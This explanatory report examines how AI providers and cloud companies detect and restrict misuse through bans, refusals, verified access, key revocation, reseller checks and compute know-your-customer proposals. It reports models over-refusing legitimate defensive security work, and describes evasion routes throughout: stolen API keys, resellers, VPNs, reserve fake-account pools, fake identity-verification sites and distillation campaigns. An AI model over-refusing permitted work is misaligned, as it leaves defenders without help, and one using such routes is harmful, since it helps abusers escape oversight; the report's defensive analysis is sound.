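Most of these customers wanted help preparing an attack. Malware development was the most common example, with 560 accounts (67.3%). Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

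Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Attackers may well have become more dangerous, since more of them were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also depends on how much the model contributed, so a more capable Claude could raise it even if the customers stayed the same. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned because it had enough detail to classify them, so they are not a random sample. The study therefore cannot show how common malicious hacking is among Claude's customers, or whether it is growing.

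It is more useful as a guide to what providers should look for. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The campaign used 30 of the catalogued techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more. It was dangerous because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help. A filter that judges each request separately could easily miss such a sequence, and Anthropic is developing ways to detect them.

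### Why the number of bans says little about misuse

A rise in bans may mean that abusers have become more active, or that the provider has become better at finding them. The same people may also be opening a new account each time they lose one, as with the anti-counterfeiting coalition's count of closed merchant accounts.

The number of accounts also depends on how an operation is organised. OpenAI banned one account in the No Bell case. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts to a single attempt to copy Claude through distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Almost all the accounts in a total that included both cases would come from the distillation attempt.

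The criteria that Chachra and colleagues used for spam blacklists (speed, coverage, penalty and ease of replacement) work better. A provider cannot measure its coverage directly, because it can count only the misuse it finds. The penalty is losing access to one company's models. To replace the account, a banned user may need only a new email address or an account with a competitor.

Providers could publish the typical time between a customer's first forbidden request and the ban, and how many banned customers they later recognised under new names. Outsiders could check whether an operation's websites and fake profiles stay active after a ban, as Vu and colleagues checked whether attacks continued after police seized the booters' domains.

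### What happened after a ban or a refusal

"Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, came back after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning another set of accounts, which were writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets.

The operators now made far fewer images with ChatGPT and wrote more scripts for short videos, including prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. The French agency VIGINUM also noticed that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. Exposure may have made images seem too risky, but it did not end the operation. The operation also had little audience to lose, since its main X account had 172 followers.

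OpenAI describes scam centres as persistent too. It says they very often try to start again after a disruption and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection, but it did not say how many succeed.

It is harder to show that a banned customer moved to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and OpenAI linked it to the same people. OpenAI presented this as an example of hopping between models, but that is an inference, because the operators might have been using both services before the first ban.

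Some people use several models by choice. A Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The person behind No Bell asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Banning such people from one model does little to stop them if another can do the same work.

The best evidence that an operation continued elsewhere concerns one that had been refused help rather than banned. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned for help polishing a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online that its models did not appear to have made.

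The refusal did not stop the campaign, though OpenAI could not see how the operators had managed without ChatGPT. They may have written the plan themselves. They may also have used a model running on their own computers, since the same user described other operations that relied on local copies of Chinese models. The campaign had little success. Its YouTube videos had no more than four views each, and the user said social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

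OpenAI learned all this because the account was still open. A provider that bans a customer immediately can lose its best source of information about what that customer does next, but waiting lets the customer keep using the model for other work.

None of these cases shows an operation that ended because it lost its accounts. A banned customer who seems to disappear may have given up, gone to a competitor or come back unrecognised, and the provider cannot easily tell which. The most recent bans are also too new to judge. OpenAI's October 2026 report covered an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles under fake journalists' names, the latest of them that same month.

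Hackers who run attacks through a model should suffer more from a sudden ban, but some are well prepared. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, switched to AI keys stolen from their victims. A Chinese-speaking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. If it kept those files on its own machines, it could resume work as soon as it had another account.

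### Do the companies warn one another?

Phishing takedown firms lost days because they refused to share their lists. AI companies share information more readily, perhaps because detecting misuse is not the main product they sell. OpenAI began its No Bell investigation after a tip from Meta, which also removed the operation's Facebook pages. The two companies have also exchanged information about scam centres, and both used it to take further action.

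Anthropic and OpenAI also say that they pass technical details to industry partners and sometimes to the authorities. Google publishes its own threat reports. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic and called itself "only one part of the world of AI".

Public reports are a slow way to warn other companies. Anthropic's September report included activity from the previous December, and an attacker who needs three hours will have finished long before publication. Private warnings can be much faster, particularly if they contain something another company can search for, such as an email address. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. An email provider or a security firm could have told OpenAI that the address was linked to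 phishing.

The published cases show that sharing warnings starts investigations, but not how often or how quickly a warning leads another company to close an account.

### Can verified access keep dangerous capabilities from attackers?

A banned customer can often find a similar model elsewhere. But if a provider restricts its most capable hacking model to approved customers, attackers may have no substitute, at least until a competitor catches up.

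OpenAI runs such a programme for security work, called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports OpenAI's test results on advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

| Access | What the customer gets | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
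| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the screening software | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95% |

Removing the screening software made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself refused them. For this kind of work, an attacker would therefore gain little from access to the lower tier but a lot from access to the higher one.

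OpenAI tries to keep attackers out by verifying applicants' identities, monitoring their use and requiring them to make legal statements about it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that from September, individual members would also need a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login.

The potential harm from misuse grew again in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. The model wrote working attacks for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first offered it to only a few approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused.

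Anthropic has some evidence that restrictions on its strongest models are working. All the hacking cases in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with the more capable Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful work.

Other explanations are possible. Attackers were already breaking into companies with the weaker models, so they may have had little need for the stronger ones. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. And someone who meant to break the rules did get past the restrictions in one distillation case, which involved a Fable or Mythos model.

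A failed break-in is more persuasive evidence that restrictions can keep attackers from a model they want. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It stole other customers' keys but never reached the model.

The same group also used bots to open accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces and get through their automated identity checks. It also sent people to fake verification sites that passed their details to the real ones. When the victims completed the genuine check, the criminals took over the verified session. An AI provider that checked identity only once, at sign-up, could be vulnerable to the same tricks.

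Knowing a customer's real name may not help much in judging intent either. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Both could have offered evidence that they were security researchers, so providers have to keep watching customers after approving them.

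Approved security firms can complicate customer checks. The earlier rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* barred customers from extending their access to outsiders. Since August, partners such as Cisco and IBM have been able to build the models into services for their own clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that the partner keeps direct control of the model. More defenders benefit, but OpenAI has to trust the partner to know who the client is, much as a domain registrar has to trust its resellers.

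Verified access could also suit biology, where a university or company can vouch for a researcher. But misuse may be harder to interrupt there. A hacker who runs an attack through a model needs it repeatedly, so a provider has many chances to notice and intervene. Someone seeking help with a dangerous pathogen might need only a few answers, and could keep them after a ban. Refusing the request therefore matters more in biology, and the results from security programmes are a poor guide to how well a provider could do that.

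### What honest customers give up

Someone hired to test a company's defences asks a model for much the same help as a criminal does. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". A standard model that completes 1.5% of advanced requests is almost useless to a professional who needs help with them.

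The companies respond by verifying defenders and then refusing fewer of their requests. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for work that both attackers and defenders do. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk, but considers wide access for defenders "crucial".

This answer works better for some researchers than for others. When OpenAI assesses an application, it considers, among other things, whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. A large firm can show that easily, but a student or an independent researcher may struggle to, even though such outsiders find many software flaws.

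Customers also give up some privacy. Some businesses pay for an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps none of their data. When OpenAI expanded its security programme in April 2026, it warned that these customers might face extra restrictions, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. A provider cannot investigate a conversation it has not kept, but a security firm may have promised its clients that nobody else would hold details of their weaknesses.

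OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, so that it can catch abusers without disrupting everyday users. This should protect someone who asks one strange question, but it also means the company has to examine more of a customer's activity before deciding whether to act.

Outsiders can rarely check companies' decisions to ban accounts. The companies choose which cases to publish, so their reports cannot show how often they ban the wrong person. They may also have an interest in the outcome. In June 2026, OpenAI banned Chinese accounts that had posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and objected to the hidden attempt to manipulate it. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI was judging critics of its own industry. The posts on X were public, but only OpenAI could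 see the conversations that tied them to China. A genuine critic mistakenly linked to such a campaign would need to know the reason for the ban and have someone other than the original investigators review it.

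## How far do stolen keys and resellers weaken a provider's control?

Account bans and identity checks target the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. A hacker may be using a key stolen from an honest company, and a reseller may be passing on requests from thousands of strangers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had used stolen keys for weeks. It also said that Chinese AI companies, to which it does not sell, had sent Claude well over 100 million requests through fake accounts. Bans did not keep those companies out. Some other measures make indirect access more expensive or less useful, though few people have measured by how much.

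### When the account holder is not the user

A provider can tell which customer a valid API key belongs to, but not who is using it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, accepted only customers who met its eligibility criteria and gave accurate names and contact details, but anyone who stole a customer's key could use the service without applying.

A thief can sell a stolen AI key, run costly work at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. Hiding weakens the provider's control most, because the account mixes honest and criminal requests, and closing it also cuts off the victim.

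A reseller forwards its customers' requests through its own accounts, so the provider sees only the reseller. Some resale is legitimate, such as when cloud companies sell models with the developer's permission. Resale becomes a problem when the provider doesn't know that an account is shared, or when nobody checks the reseller's customers.

A customer can also pretend to be in another country, usually with a VPN. These kinds of access often overlap. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, which use each key until it stops working, then switch to another.

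### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to make forbidden images. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group offered software that let people with little technical skill use those keys to make pictures with DALL-E, OpenAI's image model. They produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

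Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. Three of the users Microsoft sued do not seem to have made anything forbidden and may only have wanted access to the models. Customers like these give a reseller extra income and make its traffic look more ordinary.

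Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, about five months after it discovered the thefts. It argued that the court had authority partly because one of the group's web addresses ended in .org, and the registry that runs .org is in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation and made the case public in January.

Members of the group began guessing which of them Microsoft had sued, and some blamed one another. Others posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, accusing other members. One sender claimed that a single service selling stolen access had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm.

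In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft presented the quarrels as a sign that its action had disrupted the group and would deter others. The quarrels do suggest that members feared being identified and trusted each other less, but they don't show whether people made fewer abusive images or whether the users found another seller. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its past operations, says that the seizure cut off the group's revenue, but it gives no figures and mentions no arrests, judgment or later monitoring. In another case, the list does report that Microsoft seized 240 domains from the sellers of a phishing kit called Fake ONNX in November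 2024, and that an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

### Attacks run on other people's keys

According to Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation they had already breached. These criminals work fast enough to carry out many attacks in three weeks.

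In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) worked for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between several keys, so the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The targets were European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42. In one theft, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

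Anthropic does not report how long stolen keys usually last, and three weeks may be unusually long.

One theft can also give an attacker access to several providers' models. The Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies broke into a firm that held working keys from multiple providers, then switched to those keys to continue its attacks on that firm and others. If one provider had banned the group, it could still have used the other providers' keys.

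New keys are not hard to find. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of secret codes exposed on public web pages, found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular online services. The researchers warned the people responsible, and about half the keys were gone from the pages within two weeks. But anyone who has already copied a removed key can keep using it until the owner or provider cancels it.

### What resellers charge and what they deliver

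In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. They checked 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences whose code used language models, and found that 21 relied on at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the same web addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access.

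Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven services used free software made for redistributing access to models, so a new reseller has little to build. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished their paper.

Of the services the researchers examined closely, one charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini. In all three cases, the answers looked more like those of a different model. The researchers tested 24 combinations of service and model, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three services.

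A more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Ten advertised lower prices than the developers and ten charged the same or more. The researchers aimed for two groups of about equal size, so the split doesn't show how common discounts are. Answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the other ten. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

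The resellers' advertised prices can also be misleading. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and five of the resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The researchers checked the account balance at one of them and confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

Access through a reseller may be cheap for a banned hacker or scammer, but it does not always fully replace direct access. The buyer may get a weaker model, and the reseller can read every message. Anthropic found one gang that sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent its customers' requests to another model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Still, Wu and colleagues found no difference in answers at 11 of their 20 services, although their test could have missed a closely related substitute.

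Resellers can also support a large operation. A Chinese app studio used them to access Claude for a network of more than 20 dating apps that claimed every profile was a real person. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

### What a country ban achieves

In June 2026, OpenAI reported two groups of accounts for influence campaigns about American technology. Both had probably used VPNs to get around its ban on access from China. One group seemed to belong to a private company working for provincial governments, and the other used language typical of China's public security system. Both could have used Chinese models instead, and OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT.

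Anthropic found similar gaps when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. The search turned up about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses.

These cases show that a determined user can get around a country ban, but not how many people the ban stops, because the provider has no record of those who give up at the sign-up page or settle for a bad reseller.

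The location rule also lets a provider close an account without judging the user's purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of two researchers who were redesigning toxins. The work could have led to medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's filters had mostly let it through because they could not distinguish between these uses. Anthropic did not have to settle that question, because both researchers had broken the location rule. But the rule also shuts out scientists in the excluded countries whose work is harmless.

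### Can a provider keep out a rich and persistent company?

Distillation tests a provider's control more severely, because the unwanted customer may be a large company with skilled staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

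The companies bought access from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The September report described larger campaigns.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts | Requests per account per day |
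|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 860 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not reported | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | At least 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

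The last column shows the average number of requests per account per day, calculated from what Anthropic reported for each set of accounts. The Alibaba figure is for the busiest day, and the Moonshot and Zhipu figures are for the ten-day periods.

The exchanges in the table add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. This doesn't mean distillation grew that much, because the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. But Moonshot and DeepSeek appear in both reports, so the February bans and publicity did not stop them.

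When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool it had in reserve. A spammer with spare domain names avoids downtime in the same way.

Some companies also used Claude in ways that a check on account holders could hardly detect. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and believed the model was Moonshot's. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's conversations with American models. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought recorded conversations from data vendors, which a company can train on without having an account.

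Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which says it traced the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using technical records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic also competes with these companies, supports limits on chip exports to China, and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese firms, and that the Chinese government rejects the accusations.

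### Which remedies raise the abuser's costs?

A thief with ten spare keys, or a reseller with thousands of spare accounts, can very easily switch to another when a provider shuts one off. A remedy therefore has to use up the spares, make new ones more expensive, or make each one less useful.

**Faster key revocation** makes attackers use up their stolen keys sooner. An attacker needs two keys for a month's work if each lasts three weeks, but about 30 if each lasts a day. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already respond to some public leaks by automatically disabling the key or warning its owner. A key stolen from inside a company is harder to catch, because the first sign may be a change in how someone uses it. If the provider misreads that change, it can shut down an honest customer's product.

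Spending limits reduce what a thief can do with each stolen key and protect the owner from a large bill. They should help most when the owner normally uses the model lightly and the thief wants to run attacks around the clock. They would do little against Moonshot, whose accounts averaged about six requests a day in the period Anthropic described, fewer than many ordinary users send.

**Detecting linked accounts** could do much more damage, because the provider can close a whole pool at once. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. If a fake account cost $10 to set up, replacing 5,000 would cost $50,000, which could ruin a small reseller but would hardly matter to Alibaba. The interruption would hurt Alibaba more than the expense, but only if Anthropic also found its reserve accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also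 carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing a shared network could interrupt several companies' work.

Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a banned country. This makes fake accounts more expensive, because the operator has to find a person or convincing documents for each one. Criminals have beaten such checks elsewhere, but beating them for thousands of accounts would take much more work than opening the accounts with throwaway email addresses.

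**Duties on resellers** would work best on companies that already have permission to resell. These companies could be required to identify their customers, keep records and cut off anyone the provider has banned. Most of the services that Zhang and colleagues found have no identifiable operator, and they already break the developers' terms. If only authorised resellers faced strict duties, abusers could move to services like these.

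Unauthorised resellers still have to collect money. Wu and colleagues looked mainly for services that accept credit cards or PayPal, and found them easily. A developer could make test purchases, as brand owners did against counterfeiters, and report the merchant accounts. Unlike a brand owner, it could also see which account the reseller used, because a test request to the real model would arrive on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's published countermeasures do not mention resellers' payments. Services that take payment through Alipay or WeChat would be harder to reach, since the Chinese companies that run those systems may have little reason to help an American AI developer.

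**Lawsuits** are slow, but they can put the people behind a service at personal risk. The best measurement of their effect comes from Microsoft's case against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-ups to its services fell by about 60%. Microsoft had been identifying roughly that share of sign-ups as abusive, so the seizure seems to have stopped most of the abuse at first. The group then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024. A lawsuit is likely to frighten an individual seller more than a large company whose government rejects the accusations.

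A provider can also **make its answers less useful for copying its model**, without having to identify anyone. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic's strongest evidence for this kind of defence concerns Zhipu, which tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu's staff gave up on it and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker.

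## What can cloud companies see, and what can they stop?

Stolen keys and resellers can hide a model's real user from an API provider, but someone still has to supply the chips the model runs on, and that is usually a cloud company. The company knows who pays for each server and how long it runs, and can switch it off at any time, but usually can't see what the customer is doing. Cloud companies are therefore well placed to notice a firm training a very large model, but not a fraudster writing phishing messages, who may need only one chip for a couple of days.

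### What the provider sees in each kind of service

Cloud companies sell AI computing in three main ways. A customer can rent bare servers and install any software on them, upload a model for the cloud company to run, or buy access to a ready-made model, as users of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service do.

| | Bare servers | Customer's own model | Ready-made model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Visible | Visible | Visible |
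| Amount of use | Chips and hours | Chips and hours, or requests | Requests and tokens |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destination | Volume, timing and source of requests | Source of requests |
| Content | Normally off limits | Passes through the provider's systems, but contracts usually restrict access | Open to automatic screening, unless the contract rules it out |
| What the provider can shut off | A server or the account | The model or the account | One request or the account |

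*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and published privacy policies to describe what information cloud companies collect. Customers can fake much of the identity information, but they can't easily fake how many chips they use or for how long, because the provider measures both for billing. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise these signals, but this would probably slow down the work.

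Customers' code and data are much better protected. Providers' terms generally let staff look at them only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels it. A company that runs an uploaded model could in principle compare the model's files with those of known models, or scan the requests sent to it, but the company's terms of service would have to allow this.

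The EU's data protection rules cover information about individuals and place far fewer limits on information about companies. A provider can therefore record a corporate customer's chip use more easily than it can read the conversations of that customer's users.

Some customers can hide their code and data from the provider. Many recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't see into. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it also appeals to criminals. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will let customers prove particular facts, such as which data they used to train a model, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

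### Identity checks for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to investigate their largest AI customers, much as banks investigate theirs. The checks would apply only to customers who used more than a set amount of computing. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

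A provider would add up each customer's chip hours and convert the total into a number of calculations. It might issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. By the time a customer reached the threshold, the provider would need to know the company's registration details, its directors, and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and cut off any customer that had not completed the checks.

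The cloud company would also report certain customers to the government, such as those with unexplained funding or close links to a country of concern. The government could then order the company to stop serving them.

Egan and Heim preferred this to relying only on limits on chip sales, because a cloud company can withdraw access the same day, while a government cannot recall a chip after export. They also expected the burden to be small, because most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more, leaving few honest businesses close to it.

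Banking offers some warnings about reporting rules. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, and few banks complied before then. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on complying with financial crime rules. A similar scheme for a few dozen AI developers would cost far less, but regulators would still have to be willing to punish companies that ignored it.

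### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues built on this proposal by describing four roles that a compute provider could take on.

A **securer** protects customers' models from theft. This matters for misuse because a thief who copies a model's files can run the model without the developer's safeguards or account bans. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not government-backed hackers.

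A **record keeper** stores information about who used which machines and when. These records can help investigators trace an incident to a person or company, but they don't prevent misuse by themselves. Providers already collect most of the information needed.

A **verifier** checks customers' identities and whether their work matches their description of it. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably confirm the identity of large customers, estimate how much computing they had used, and recognise a large training run. Providers could not confirm details such as the training data without looking inside customers' files.

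An **enforcer** restricts or withdraws service. Closing an account is easy, and providers do it routinely. Blocking one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work alone is much harder on rented servers, because the provider doesn't know which models are running there.

The verifier's job is the least certain. Training a very large model keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy and exchanging data with one another in regular patterns, but sends little traffic to the outside internet. In one set of experiments described by Heim and colleagues, software trained on such signals distinguished AI jobs built on ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy.

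That accuracy may not be good enough. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs it should report. If the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job, it will probably find nine or all ten of those runs, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms. Checking only customers with thousands of chips would remove most of the false alarms. The experimenters also ran most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so commercial data centres would probably be harder to monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their jobs.

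Even perfect software of this kind would not recognise most misuse. It could distinguish training a model from running one, but a model that answers a shop's customers uses the chips in the same way as one that deceives phishing victims.

### How much computing does phishing need?

A rough calculation shows how small a harmful job can be. Suppose a phisher wants to hold a million exchanges with potential victims, each 600 tokens long, using a model with 30 billion active parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses to produce each token. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the job needs

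2 × 30 billion × 600 × 1 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The best-known American threshold for training a model was 10²⁶ operations, about 2.8 million times as many as the phisher needs. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. At the same rate, the phisher needs one H100 for about two days, which would cost roughly $140 if the chip rents for $3 an hour.

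The rate is for training, and a badly organised phishing operation might use its chip less efficiently. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would need one chip for less than three weeks.

The table adds two larger jobs: a phishing campaign a thousand times the size, and the distillation of a 30-billion-parameter model from 151 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The distillation estimate assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange and the usual estimate of about six training operations per parameter for each token.

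| Job | Operations | H100 chip-days | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million phishing exchanges | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 2.8 million times |
| One billion phishing exchanges | 3.6 × 10²² | 1,900 | 2,800 times |
| Distillation from 151 million exchanges | 5.4 × 10²² | 2,900 | 1,800 times |
| Training run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 5.4 million | – |

A billion exchanges in a month would take about 65 chips, a number that many ordinary businesses rent. To include the smallest job in the table, a government would have to lower the threshold to two chip-days and investigate almost everyone who uses AI chips.

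A threshold like this can reveal a company secretly training one of the world's largest models, or a military contractor renting the capacity to do so. It can't reveal people who use existing models for fraud, malware, propaganda or sexual images. It also misses some small specialised models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, a gap Egan and Heim acknowledged in their proposal. They thought a threshold low enough to cover every harmful model would collect too much information to be useful, and left such models to other safeguards.

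### Can customers get around the checks?

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to divide the work among several providers, but Egan and Heim argued that developers of the largest models want all their chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. Customers who want thousands of chips also usually request them in advance and negotiate with sales staff, so the provider knows about the order early. Heim and colleagues suggested measuring the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, since a customer who splits training among providers will still use an unusual number of chips at any one time.

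Providers could also compare their customer lists. American competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, but regulators said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Two providers can use cryptographic methods to find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

These replies are fairly convincing for large training runs. But running a model is much easier to split across providers, because each copy can answer requests without communicating with the others. A phisher could put one copy with each of ten providers and lose almost nothing.

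Shell companies can hide a customer's real owner. Egan and Heim argued that so few customers would exceed the threshold that government investigators could examine suspicious ones individually. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe software that searches company filings for concealed links to restricted firms. They rate these stronger identity checks as moderately effective, but only for screening customers before a sale, because the checks can't detect what a customer does later.

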